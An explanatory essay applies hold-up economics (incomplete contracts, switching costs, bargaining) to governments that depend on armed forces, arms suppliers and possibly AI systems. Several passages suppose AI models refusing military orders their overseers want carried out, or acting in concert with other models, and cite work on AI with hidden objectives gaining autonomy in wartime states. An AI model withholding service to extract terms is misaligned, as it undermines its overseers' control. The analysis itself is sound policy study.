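# Hold-up power of armed forces that a government cannot quickly replace

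## What hold-up means and why armed forces are exposed to it

In economics, hold-up occurs when one party to an agreement waits until the other has committed itself, then uses the other's dependence to demand better terms than they agreed. Economists developed the idea to explain dealings between firms and their suppliers. It also applies to national defence because a government usually relies on a few companies and one body of trained forces, and would need months or years to replace them. During that time, those companies and forces can ask for things that no contract provided for.

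### A plant with one customer

Suppose a glassmaker builds a plant next to a brewery to make a bottle of unusual shape. The plant costs $10 million. The brewery has promised $15 million for the bottles over the plant's life, and materials and wages will come to $4 million, so the glassmaker expects to clear $1 million. Once the plant is built, the brewery offers only $8 million. Nobody else wants that bottle. The new offer would still leave the glassmaker $4 million after running costs, while the best other use of the plant, making jam jars, would leave $3 million. So the glassmaker accepts and loses $6 million on a plant it would not have built if the brewery had offered $8 million at the start.

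The plant is a relationship-specific asset, meaning equipment, training or know-how worth much more with the present partner than with any other. It earns $11 million over running costs at the original price, but would earn $3 million making jam jars. The $8 million difference is the quasi-rent, the part of an asset's value that the owner would lose by moving it to its next best use or user. The brewery can take no more than this, because at a price below $7 million the glassmaker would do better making jars.

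The brewery is vulnerable too. Suppose its filling line takes only this bottle, a refit would cost $2 million, and the brewery would lose $4 million in sales during the work. Its switching cost (everything a buyer pays or loses when changing providers) is then $6 million, and the glassmaker could use the same tactic to push the price up.

A contract can often prevent this, but most contracts for anything complicated are incomplete. They omit some situations or cover them in terms that no court can enforce. If beer sales fall by a third and the contract has no clause for that, the brewery can present its lower offer as a reasonable adjustment. It then matters a good deal who owns the plant, and economists have built a theory of ownership on that observation.

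Harrison's university lecture slides on the economics of war, *The Cold War* (2019), apply the same reasoning to a defence ministry and a contractor. The contractor sinks an amount F into specialised facilities, and the ministry sinks an amount S into finding and vetting the contractor. The contractor would then absorb losses of up to F to keep the ministry as a customer, and the ministry would tolerate poor quality worth up to S to avoid a new search. Harrison words the threat as "Pay me – or I will hurt you more than you can hurt me." Who gets more depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it would get by leaving and dealing with someone else. The ministry's position is stronger when suppliers compete, and the contractor's is stronger when it has other lines of business. Over the longer run, both sides foresee the danger and invest too little.

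Harrison's S covers only the cost of searching again. A government whose forces have stopped working would probably lose more from what an enemy does before the replacement is ready.

Much of the defence literature concerns the opposite case, in which the government holds up its suppliers. In a German example from Harrison, Hermann Göring demanded in December 1936 that private steel firms invest in plants for low-grade domestic iron ore. The firms refused because they expected higher costs, lost export markets and too much dependence on government orders, so the state set up its own company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring. Harrison also cites a *Fortune* survey of October 1940 in which 59% of American businessmen reported reluctance to take on rearmament contracts. The survey is weaker evidence, since the businessmen could have had many other reasons for their reluctance. Still, the German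 firms' refusal shows that people with money at stake anticipated hold-up and acted on it before signing anything.

### Why defence fits the pattern

A government is usually the only domestic buyer of major weapons. Smith (2022), in *Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, points out that it often also pays for research and decides on exports, and sometimes owns the arms company. Arms companies' facilities have few alternative uses, and Smith describes the result as mutual dependency, even though the government's roles appear to give it a strong bargaining position.

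The Pentagon can shop around for boots and fuel, but it has few sellers to choose from for the equipment that takes longest to replace. Smith cites Department of Defense figures for 2021 showing that 90% of US defence contracts by number, but only 52% by value, went through competition. In major weapons systems, the rate ranged from 15% to 40%.

Weapons also stay in service longer than anyone can foresee. The B-52 bomber entered service in 1955, and the US Air Force hopes that new engines will keep it flying until 2050. Smith notes that the technology sometimes does not exist when the military writes the requirement. Harrison adds that much military equipment is an "experience good", whose quality the buyer can judge only by using it. A ministry that switched providers would therefore be unable to be sure of the new system's quality until it had used it heavily.

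A government would have to replace more than the hardware. Smith follows Britain's National Audit Office in treating a military capability as, for example, a tank with a trained crew that can communicate with others on the battlefield, meet identified threats and keep the vehicle in repair. Armed forces often receive a new technology before they know how to use it well, and learning takes a long time. Replacement time, which runs from the decision to drop a provider until a substitute works equally well, therefore includes the time needed to train crews, set up workshops and develop habits of command.

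Secrecy makes hold-up worse because it limits bidding to rivals with the necessary clearances and keeps outsiders from judging whether a provider's demand is fair. For example, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, requests $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence" in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), with the details available only at a higher classification.

A defence ministry, like a private company, can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and this works well enough for ordinary purchases. It works badly when the border needs guarding tonight and a verdict would take a year. It may not work at all against the armed forces themselves, because court orders ultimately depend on the state's power to enforce them, and the armed forces control that power.

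A brewery can make up a summer's lost sales later, but a state that loses a province during a six-month gap in its defences may never get it back, and damages from a contractor would not restore it. This point and the one about courts are inferences from the theory, not measured results. They suggest that a government would give up more to avoid an interruption than a commercial buyer with the same sums at stake.

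### Hold-up, coup and refusal

A general is using hold-up if he tells the president that the border divisions will stay in barracks until the defence budget doubles. He wants his relationship with the government to continue on better terms, and he threatens to withhold his forces to get them. If he sends tanks to the presidential palace, that is a coup, because he is taking the power to set the terms instead of bargaining over them. If the divisions disobey an order to fire on a crowd and want nothing in return, that is refusal.

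A government needs different protection against a hold-up, a coup and a plain refusal. If a substitute force could take over the border within a week, the government can ignore the general's demand. The same force is of little use once tanks surround the palace, unless it is armed, nearby and willing to fight. In a plain refusal, there is no demand to meet. The president can withdraw the order or find someone else to carry it out, but the gap in the country's defences may be just as wide as in a hold-up.

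In real cases, hold-up will be hard to tell apart from the threat of a coup. A general who hints at a coup to get a bigger budget is also bargaining, but by threatening to attack the government rather than to withhold service. Someone who sees only that the budget went up cannot tell which threat caused the increase.

The terms can also be something other than money, such as a say in appointments, immunity from prosecution or limits on how a weapon may be used. A refusal "until the policy changes" counts as hold-up if the condition is new, regardless of its merits. A provider that only insists on limits already in the contract is not engaging in hold-up, because a government that wants those limits removed is the one asking for new terms.

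Hold-up can also happen without an open threat. Harrison calls effort that falls short in skill and care "shading", and a contractor can shade on quality wherever the contract does not specify it. To outsiders, shading looks much like incompetence, so the record of open disputes probably understates how often it happens.

### Who can withhold the service

The provider may be the company that supplies a system, the commanders who run the force, or, in a possible future, the AI systems themselves.

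A company has shareholders and creditors, so lawsuits and lost orders hurt it. A government can also pay for a second source, another supplier kept able to deliver the same thing. A 2026 dispute with Anthropic led the Pentagon to replace Claude, the company's AI model. More drastically, the state can own the supplier, as Britain did with its Royal Ordnance Factories.

Soviet experience suggests that under state ownership the hold-up problem persists inside the state. The government no longer had to bargain with private shareholders, but it still had to deal with managers who knew more than the ministry did. It taxed the profits of its arms factories, covered their losses, paid for their investment and made its plans compulsory. Yet where quality mattered, according to Harrison, producers could still refuse a contract or hold out for one based on high costs, and they cut quality after signing.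 The state stationed military officers in every defence factory to reject bad deliveries, which Harrison judges inefficient. Stalin also worried that a powerful military-industrial complex could threaten his own authority.

A second tank factory does nothing to reduce commanders' hold-up power, since the same officers would command the new tanks. A government can instead use counterbalancing, which means dividing armed power among separate forces so that none can dictate to it. But counterbalancing does little to reduce a manufacturer's hold-up power if every force flies the same aircraft and gets its spare parts from that manufacturer. Commanders also have a weakness that companies lack, because a general can carry out a threat to keep an army in barracks only if thousands of soldiers go along with it.

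AI systems would fit neither remedy well. It is unclear what a fine or a prison sentence would mean to one. A government that owned the computers and the model files would still have no guarantee that the model would follow its orders. Two rival services that each ran a copy of the same model would be formally separate, but if the model refused an order in one, it would probably refuse in the other.

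Who the provider is depends on who could end the refusal. If a model declines certain orders because its developer trained it to, and the developer could remove that training next month, then the developer is the provider and the government is bargaining with a company. The AI systems are themselves the provider only if the developer, like the government, wants to end the refusal but cannot.

There is almost no direct evidence on that last case. The nearest work is *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, in which Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider how smaller wars could lead people to lose control of advanced AI. They argue that a fragile state in a long war may lose administrative and military capacity and turn to AI systems for intelligence, coordination and decisions. A system with hidden objectives would then have more information, power and autonomy with which to pursue them.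 They call this the most speculative part of their work, decline to quantify it, and add that the effect could shrink or even reverse if AI assists human decision-makers and effective oversight stays in place. They do not discuss bargaining, but a state that had let its human staff decline in this way would also have a very long replacement time, which is the condition for hold-up.

### How far AI runs armed forces today

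At the end of 2026, no publicly known armed force is AI-operated, meaning that AI systems do most of the planning, coordination and operation of weapons. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thinks the technology for drones to operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise. The United States is still running competitive trials of software meant to let one person direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*.

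Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees its drones and other unmanned systems. That was about 240 times the $225.9 million the group had that year. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the figure was $53.6 billion and covered all unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance.

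The Department of War breaks down a request of the same size under the heading "Drone Dominance":

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned vehicles and signalling demand to industry | 16.9 |
| Defence against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Logistics under attack | 13.5 |
| Software and controls that let autonomous systems work together | 4.5 |
| Personnel, exercises and sustainment | 4.3 |

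The fourth line comes closest to AI coordination of a force, and makes up less than a tenth of the total. A separate request of $46 billion would pay for AI infrastructure, centred on government-owned computing. That could reduce the Pentagon's dependence on other people's data centres, though it would still need a supplier for the models that run on the machines.

Congress had not granted most of this by late November. The $53.6 billion was part of a $350 billion package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority. On 14 October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for the money, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026), and the House had backed only $60 billion, largely for munitions and the costs of current conflicts.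 Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) quotes Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

The Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a much smaller sum through the ordinary spending process. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of its draft spending bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group. The draft still needed a Senate vote and an agreement with the House, and UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027* reported that temporary government funding would run out on 11 December. Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would buy and deploy autonomous systems for all the services, has a target date of 1 October 2027.

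## Incomplete contracts: who has leverage when the agreement is silent

The theory of hold-up grew out of economists' attempts to explain why some firms make their own parts while others buy them. To do so, they had to work out how much one partner could take from another, and whether buying the partner out would prevent this. Their answers help explain how a government could own all its weapons and still have to bargain with the people who operate them.

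### How much there is to take

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printing press. A publisher pays the owner $5,500 a day to print its pages. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying it off costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. If he had to move the press, it would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore $3,000 a day ($5,500 less $1,500 less $1,000), and a publisher with no local rival could take all of it.

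Suppose a second publisher would pay $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. The first publisher can then push the price down only to just above $3,500, so it can take only $2,000 a day. Klein and colleagues call this the appropriable part of the quasi-rent. The press is as hard to move as before, but having a second publisher available saves the owner $1,000 a day, even if that publisher never uses the press.

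The press owner also has leverage over the publisher. He can report breakdowns or high repair costs that the publisher would struggle to disprove, or threaten to pull the press out in breach of contract. A court might forbid that, but the threat is credible because a newspaper loses a great deal from even a short stoppage. Klein and colleagues suggest this is one reason newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers generally do not. A book can wait a few weeks, and a printer anywhere in the country can produce it. Defence is more like a newspaper, because even a short interruption can do great harm.

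Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes how a buyer and a supplier come to depend on each other once they have invested in assets specific to their relationship, even if the buyer first chose among many bidders. The partners usually adjust in good faith when the contract does not cover an event, but one of them may gain more by abandoning the cooperative spirit of the deal if the disturbance is large enough. For a military contract, the obvious disturbance is a war. By then, a ministry that held an honest competition among six suppliers may have only one that it can use.

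A clear contract may not help much either. In the 1970s Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium, arguing that delivery had become commercially impossible. Klein and colleagues report that nearly three years later the courts had still not decided the lawsuits, and that the customers who had settled had accepted substantially less than their contracts entitled them to. The economist Paul Joskow interpreted the cancellation as a risk the parties had anticipated, which would mean it was not hold-up, but the customers still had to wait.

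### What ownership changes

One remedy is for the party that fears hold-up to buy the other's assets. *An Economist's Perspective on the Theory of the Firm* criticizes Williamson's case for this because he does not explain why an employee would be less likely than an outside contractor to exploit the buyer. It adds that he leaves the drawbacks of a merger unclear, though there must be some, or the whole economy would be one firm.

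In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart divide rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book, the book sells well, and the contract doesn't cover a second printing. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. Both sides gain from the extra copies, so they will probably agree, but a printer who owns the press will get a larger share of the gain because he can refuse. The drawback of buying out the printer is that he then has less reason to put effort into the business.

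Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define ownership of an asset solely as the power to exclude others from using it. A customer that owns the machines can dismiss one worker and keep everything else, whereas a customer of an independent firm can only drop the whole firm, including its workers and machines.

They illustrate this with a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that is useful only on this yacht, and the resulting cruises would be worth 240 to the one tycoon who wants them. The yacht also needs a skipper, but plenty are available. The chef, skipper and tycoon cannot write a long-term contract, so they bargain after the chef has trained, and everyone whose agreement is necessary gets an equal share. The last row of the table differs from the original example only in that the skipper is irreplaceable.

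| Owner of the yacht | Can others replace the skipper? | Who must agree | Chef's share | Does the chef train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipper | Yes | Chef, tycoon, skipper | 80 | No |
| Tycoon | Yes | Chef, tycoon | 120 | Yes |
| Tycoon | No | Chef, tycoon, skipper | 80 | No |

Training would create a net gain of 140, but in the first and third rows the chef would lose 20 by training and so doesn't train. This underinvestment is the main harm from hold-up in these models. In the third row, the skipper could claim a third of the proceeds despite having no ownership or investment.

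Hart and Moore call an agent indispensable to an asset if, in any group without that agent, the asset adds nothing to the return on the members' investments. In symbols, agent *i* is indispensable to asset *a* if *vʲ*(*S*, *A*) = *vʲ*(*S*, *A* without *a*) for every group *S* that lacks *i*, where *A* is any set of assets that includes *a*, and *vʲ* is the extra value that the group gets from a little more investment by member *j*. For example, a yacht that nobody in the group can sail adds nothing to the value of a chef's training. If everyone is indispensable to every asset, it makes no difference who owns the assets.

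### Owning the weapons without the skill to use them

Here the state is in the tycoon's position and the provider is in the skipper's. A government that legally owns every drone and data centre can lock the provider out, but if nobody else can run the equipment, the government then cannot use its own defences.

A harvest example in Klein and colleagues has the same structure. A farmer has spent $300,000 on a peach crop that is now ripe and worth $400,000. Picking should cost $45,000 and transport $5,000. The pickers form a union that can keep other pickers out, and they demand $390,000. The farmer owns the land, the trees and the fruit, but he accepts because he would otherwise lose the crop, and the deal leaves him $5,000 after transport. The union can do this only once, since he will not grow another crop on those terms. A government cannot respond as the farmer does, because it cannot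 give up defence for a year.

Klein and colleagues observe that if an employee can cheat a machine's owner because only he knows how to maintain it, the asset that matters is his skill, which the owner has failed to buy. The law forbids buying people, so an employer has to rely on contracts and reputation. Grossman and Hart assume that an asset does what its owner decides, which is true of a printing press but not necessarily of an AI model. If a model did not carry out an order that the contract had not foreseen, the state would formally hold the residual rights, but the decision would in practice depend on the model's training. This is an inference from their theory, which did not consider such assets.

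A general who needs thousands of willing soldiers depends on something like what Hart and Moore call a "key group", in which more than half the members must take part for an asset to be productive. If an air force depended on its pilots in this way, a few rebellious ones could not ground it, but a single AI model that flew every aircraft could.

Hart and Moore prove that an indispensable agent should own the asset, because this leaves fewer parties to bargain with and so encourages everyone to invest. Taken literally, this means a state should hand its weapons to the only force that can use them. But the theorem assumes that someone can enforce the agreed ownership, and it ranks arrangements only by the investment they encourage, leaving out the danger that an armed owner might dictate to everyone else.

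One criticism of the theory, reported in *Theory of Firm Scope* (Hart and Holmstrom, 2002), is that it describes owner-managed firms better than large companies, where chief executives often own little before or after a merger. A defence ministry is even less like an owner-managed firm, since neither the minister nor the generals own the tanks. Knowing that the state owns the weapons therefore doesn't tell us which officials could in practice deny a provider access to them.

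### Public forces and private weapons makers

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* which services a government should run itself. In their model, a manager can look for ways to improve quality and ways to cut costs, but cutting costs may damage quality that no contract can specify. A private contractor cuts too much because it keeps all the savings. A public employee has little reason to look for either kind of idea, since carrying it out requires the government's approval.

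"The Proper Scope of Government" concludes that the case for direct government provision is very strong for police and armed forces, while the case for private contractors is strong for weapons production. In the paper's model, private provision suits activities where new ideas matter a great deal and cost-cutting does limited harm. A government can test a missile before it pays for a thousand, but it can hardly write a contract that specifies how soldiers should use force in a crisis.

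An AI-operated force would blur this distinction. If a weapon is supplied with the AI that operates it, a government that believes it is buying equipment is also contracting out part of its soldiers' work. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny were concerned more with poor service than with a supplier suddenly withdrawing service, so their argument covers only part of the problem.

### The Fisher Body dispute

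The best-known case of hold-up is also one of the most disputed. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body. Making the bodies required specialised metal-stamping machines, and the commitment was meant to stop General Motors from forcing the price down once the machines were in place. To protect General Motors, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, capped it based on what other buyers paid, and sent price disputes to arbitration.

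Demand then shifted towards closed cars, which made up more than 65% of General Motors' production by 1924. Fisher was making far more bodies for each dollar of capital, but the pricing formula did not pass the saving on to General Motors. According to Klein and colleagues, Fisher also refused to build its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors found the arrangement intolerable and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926. Much of this account rests on testimony that Alfred Sloan, the former head of General Motors, gave in the early 1950s in an antitrust case about something else. He was recalling events from about 25 years earlier, and he had been on the buyer's side.

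Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article started this line of research, rejected the story in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000). He concluded from the historical evidence that Fisher had not used inefficient methods to inflate its costs or refused to build near its customer. Klein had already returned to the merger in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), where he put more weight on the know-how embedded in Fisher's organisation than on its machines.

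The case is too uncertain to prove that hold-up leads to mergers, but we can learn about dependence from either account. General Motors had bought 60% of Fisher in 1919, yet Klein and colleagues argue that the Fisher brothers kept complete control. If they are right, the people who ran the business could still hold up its majority owner. If Coase is right, General Motors depended heavily on one supplier for seven years without being exploited, so dependence alone is not enough to predict hold-up.

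### Whether a cleverer contract could close the gap

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) challenged the foundation of the theory. People who cannot describe a future weapon may still be able to foresee what it could be worth to them. If so, they can agree now on a procedure that will bring out the truth later, and the details missing from the contract need not matter.

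In a simple version of such a procedure, a system turns out to be worth either 100 or 200 to the government, and both sides know which, but a court does not. The government states a value. If it claims 100, the contractor may challenge, in which case the government pays a fine and receives an offer to buy at 150. If the system is worth 200, the government will accept, which exposes the lie, and the contractor collects the fine. If it is worth 100, the government declines, and the contractor pays a penalty for a false challenge. Each side can work this out beforehand, so the government tells the truth and neither side pays a fine or penalty.

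Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the two sides may be unable to bind themselves to such a procedure. When it requires an outcome that is bad for both, such as abandoning a worthwhile sale, they will renegotiate. If they cannot rule out renegotiation and the possibilities are complex enough, the contract may be worth hardly more than no contract. They had already argued in their 1990 paper that such schemes would be of limited use when a party can threaten not to trade. In the case of armed forces, this reply seems the stronger argument, because the provider threatens to withhold its service, and a fine deters the provider only if the state can collect it.

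Governments can also have trouble committing to an agreement. Spiegel (1996), in *The Role of Debt in Procurement Contracts*, models a buyer, such as a foreign government, that no court can hold to its promises. The contractor invests too little as a result, but it can strengthen its bargaining position by taking out loans that its contract with the buyer does not cover. A low price would bankrupt an indebted firm and leave its shareholders with nothing, just as if there were no deal, so the firm can credibly refuse. This sometimes causes worthwhile deals to fail. Spiegel cites a 1974 finding that US defence contractors had twice the debt-to-equity ratio of firms in general, although many other factors could explain the difference.

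### Reputation and the last demand

Most firms keep their word without going to court because they want future business. According to Klein and colleagues, a provider will keep its promises if the profits it expects from the relationship, above what it could earn elsewhere, are worth more today than the most it could gain by breaking them. The buyer can ensure this by paying a premium, which has to rise with the possible gain from cheating and the time it takes to switch suppliers.

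Suppose a provider earns a premium of $50 million at the end of each year and discounts future income at 10% a year. If it expects the relationship to last indefinitely, the premium is worth $500 million today, and a one-time gain of $400 million would not tempt it. With three years left, the premium is worth about $124 million, and the same gain would be tempting. After the last payment, the provider has no future premium to lose. A foreseeable end can undermine cooperation well before it comes, because a buyer that expects exploitation in the last year has no reason to trust the provider in the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year.

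Klein and colleagues suggest ways around this, such as a deposit with a third party or a brand name that the owner can sell and so wants to protect to the end. Neither helps much with commanders. A general about to retire cannot sell his reputation for loyalty to his successor. Klein and colleagues make a similar point about union leaders, who cannot sell their position and so tend to maximise what they gain during their tenure.

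*How Blackwater Takes Uncle Sam for a Ride* (Fahn and Hadjer, 2014) applies the logic of repeated dealing to private military companies. In its model, the state can see whether a mission succeeds but not how hard the company works. The state rewards success with profitable future contracts, which count as a bonus in the model.

In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 10 to the state and failure nothing. The company chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of success, at a cost of 10*e*². An effort of 0.5 would maximize their combined gain. But a bonus of *b* for success leads the company to choose *e* = *b*/20, and the state keeps the most, an average of 1.25 per mission, by offering 5, which produces an effort of only 0.25. Suppose the state's own troops would succeed half the time but leave it only 0.75 after the cost of deploying them. The state then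 hires the company, even though the company succeeds only a quarter of the time.

The state must also have a reason to pay the bonus. If it withholds the bonus, it saves 5 now but loses the company's trust and has to use its own troops, at a loss of 0.5 on every later mission. Its promise to pay is therefore credible only if it values the next mission at least 91% as much as the present one. If it had no usable troops and had to abandon later missions, it would lose 1.25 on each one, and 80% would be enough. Better national forces therefore make the state's promise less credible, and the company may work less hard.

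A government with capable forces of its own is less exposed to its provider's demands, but the provider has less reason to expect future contracts. This complicates the usual advice to improve one's outside option. The result applies only to limited cases, because Fahn and Hadjer assume that the state has all the bargaining power, so the company can shirk but cannot issue an ultimatum.

Fahn and Hadjer's background material suggests that the threat of lost business can be weak in practice. In 2007 employees of the American security company Blackwater killed 17 Iraqi civilians. The company lost its US government contracts in Iraq, according to a misconduct database they cite, but won new ones in Afghanistan. In 2010 US agencies had more than 260,000 contractor employees in the two countries, more than their own military and civilian staff there. Although the killings were misconduct rather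 than hold-up, a government that needs contractors this much will find it hard to avoid any of them for long.

Reputation therefore seems likely to restrain small, repeated demands better than one very large one. A provider that asks for a little more each year has future income to protect, but the prospect of losing that income won't restrain it if a single demand is worth more, particularly if the demand is for something permanent, such as immunity from prosecution.

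Deciding to replace a provider can itself remove this restraint. Once a government announces that a substitute will take over in 18 months, the provider has only 18 months of income left to lose, while the government still depends on it for almost all of that time. Klein and colleagues' condition implies that the provider would be most tempted to make a final, large demand during that period.

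## Switching costs and bargaining: how large a concession can be

If a provider demands more than the government would lose by replacing it, it can expect to be replaced. Some economists have studied this limit by looking at customers who find it costly to change suppliers, and others by looking at how two parties divide a gain.

### Low prices first, high prices later

Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) traces switching costs to investments that a customer would have to repeat for a new seller, such as learning to use a software package. These costs let the current seller charge more. Sellers foresee this and compete for new customers with introductory offers, a pattern Klemperer calls "bargain-then-ripoff" pricing.

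Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, show how this works in a two-period model. As an invented example, suppose that either of two firms could supply an air force's drone software at a cost of 100 in the first year and 60 in the second, and that changing firms would cost the air force 30. In the second year, the firm that won the contract can charge just under 90, because switching to a rival that charges 60 would cost the air force 90 in total. Both firms foresee that profit of 30, so competition for the contract drives the first-year price down to 70. The air force pays 160 in all, the same as it would have paid without switching costs.

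In this simple case, the early discount fully compensates the buyer for the later overcharge. Farrell and Klemperer point out that a discount that large might require a negative first price. If a contract cost 500 to fulfil and later let the firm overcharge the government by 2,600, the firm would have to pay the government 2,100 for the contract. Firms may also spend their expected profits on marketing instead of discounts, which for an arms company could mean lobbying. Commanders do not bid for their posts, so a government gets no advance discount from a general who later exploits its dependence.

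Switching costs can change over time. Some are learning costs, which a customer pays only once for each supplier. An air force that has trained its staff on two systems can switch between them fairly cheaply, though it might still face transaction costs, such as those of returning rented equipment, each time. Sellers can also raise switching costs on purpose. Klemperer gives the example of Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors could not sell blades to fit them.

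Most theoretical models imply that switching costs raise sellers' profits, but Klemperer acknowledges that there is little convincing evidence of this from real markets. The most relevant study that Farrell and Klemperer cite is Greenstein's (1993) work on US federal agencies that bought mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy from their existing vendor, even after Greenstein accounted for other reasons they might have preferred it. This suggests that switching costs discouraged customers from changing vendors, but not that vendors charged them more.

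### What each side has if they disagree

The switching cost limits what a provider can charge, but the two sides may settle for less. Suppose a government and its provider would gain 100 a month between them from an agreement. They take turns making offers, one a month, until one is accepted, and each values a gain 10% less if it comes a month later. The side that goes first should offer about 47 and keep about 53, because the other side could refuse and get about 53 with its own offer next month, which is worth about 47 now. If they made offers every hour, the split would be almost equal.

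Patience matters a good deal in this model. If delay reduced the value of the gain three times as fast for the government as for the provider, the government would get only a quarter of the gain. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) sets out the model in detail.

Bargainers may also settle because they fear that talks will collapse. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) found that with either motive, the result approaches the Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle in any one round becomes negligible. This solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains from agreement, (*x* − *q*)(*y* − *r*), where *x* and *y* are the payoffs to the government and the provider, and *q* and *r* are what each would have without an agreement.

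It is easy to use the wrong numbers for *q* and *r*. A government's outside option, hiring someone else, is different from its fallback payoff, which is what it gets while the dispute continues. For a worker on strike, for example, the outside option is a job elsewhere and the fallback payoff is strike pay. If both sides are equally patient and the provider gets nothing during a dispute, the monthly 100 would divide as follows:

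| What the government has besides the provider | Government's share | Provider's share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 50 |
| A replacement worth 30 a month | 50 | 50 |
| A replacement worth 70 a month | 70 | 30 |
| A reserve that supplies 30 a month during the dispute | 65 | 35 |

The replacement worth 30 makes no difference, because the provider knows that the government would not give up 50 to get 30. A replacement worth 70 forces the provider to match it. The reserve helps even though the government would never choose it permanently, because it secures 30 whatever happens and the two sides divide the other 70 equally, leaving the government with 65. A fallback payoff like the reserve therefore improves the government's share in every bargain, while an outside option like the replacement only caps what the provider can demand.

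*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) criticises economists for often treating outside options as if they were the payoffs each side receives during a disagreement. A defence ministry that made this mistake would overestimate the bargaining value of a poor replacement force.

The rule for outside options is less general than the table suggests, because it depends on when a bargainer can leave. In the basic model, a bargainer can leave only after hearing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that Shaked let bargainers leave as soon as the other side refused their offer. The other side could then rationally either believe or ignore a threat that an offer was final.

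Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* studies a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 70, the outside option principle predicts a price of 70. This prediction holds if the bargainers ignore what happened in earlier rounds. Without that restriction, very patient bargainers could settle on any price from 50 to 100, possibly after a costly delay. A government with one contract to award is in a similar position to the seller, so a good second bidder may not guarantee it the terms the principle predicts.

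### A formula for the maximum concession

A government's maximum concession is the most it would give up to avoid the cost of replacing its provider. The formula below is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from any published study.

*M* = *K* + *T*(1 − *s*)*v*

*M* is the maximum concession, and *K* is the conversion cost, which covers new equipment, contracts and training. Replacement takes *T* months, during which a fallback supplies a share *s* of the normal service, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The expected monthly loss without any defence is *v*. For example, if an undefended country faces a 1% chance each month of an attack that would cause a loss of 10,000, *v* is 100. *K* is 200 in this example.

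If replacement takes 24 months and the government has no fallback, *M* is 200 + 24 × 100 = 2,600. Most of this comes from the months of weak defence, so a lower conversion cost would not reduce *M* much. A human reserve that could do 40% of the work would reduce *M* to 200 + 24 × 0.6 × 100 = 1,640.

In an AI-operated force, the government could instead keep a standby model from another AI developer installed and tested. If switching to it took one month, *M* would be 200 + 100 = 300.

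But the standby model might refuse for the same reason as the provider, or in concert with it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of this, and that the government would then need the full 24 months to build a new force. *M* is then 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 2,600 = 530, more than three-quarters above the original 300. This assumes that the government learns of the refusal before it spends anything on the switch. If it found out only after paying for the conversion and losing a month, *M* would be 560.

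With these numbers, the standby model is better than the human reserve unless the chance of joint refusal exceeds about 58%. If the government used both, and the reserve covered 40% of the service during either kind of replacement, *M* would fall to about 398.

The formula assumes that the substitute supplies nothing until the day it is ready. If its capability grew steadily over the 24 months, it would cover half the service on average, and *M* would be 1,400. The formula also counts the chance of attack separately for every month, as if a country could suffer several such attacks. If only one could happen, the chance of an attack over 24 months would be about 21%, and *M* would be about 2,340.

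The monthly loss *v* is the least stable number. If a crisis raised the chance of attack to 10% a month, *M* would be 24,200 without a fallback and 1,200 with a fully reliable standby model. A provider would therefore gain most by making its demand when war seemed likely. An enemy that learned of the dispute might also become more willing to attack, so a public threat to withhold service could raise *v*.

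### How much of the maximum the provider gets

Suppose that talks might collapse at any time, and that the government would then replace the provider. The government would lose *M*, and the provider would lose *L*, such as future profits or officers' pensions. If they instead agree on a concession *C*, the government is better off by *M* − *C* than if talks collapse, and the provider by *C* + *L*. If they split the gain equally, *M* − *C* = *C* + *L*, so *C* = (*M* − *L*)/2.

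| Case | Maximum concession | Equal split if *L* = 0 | Equal split if *L* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months, no fallback | 2,600 | 1,300 | 1,200 |
| 24 months, reserve supplying 40% | 1,640 | 820 | 720 |
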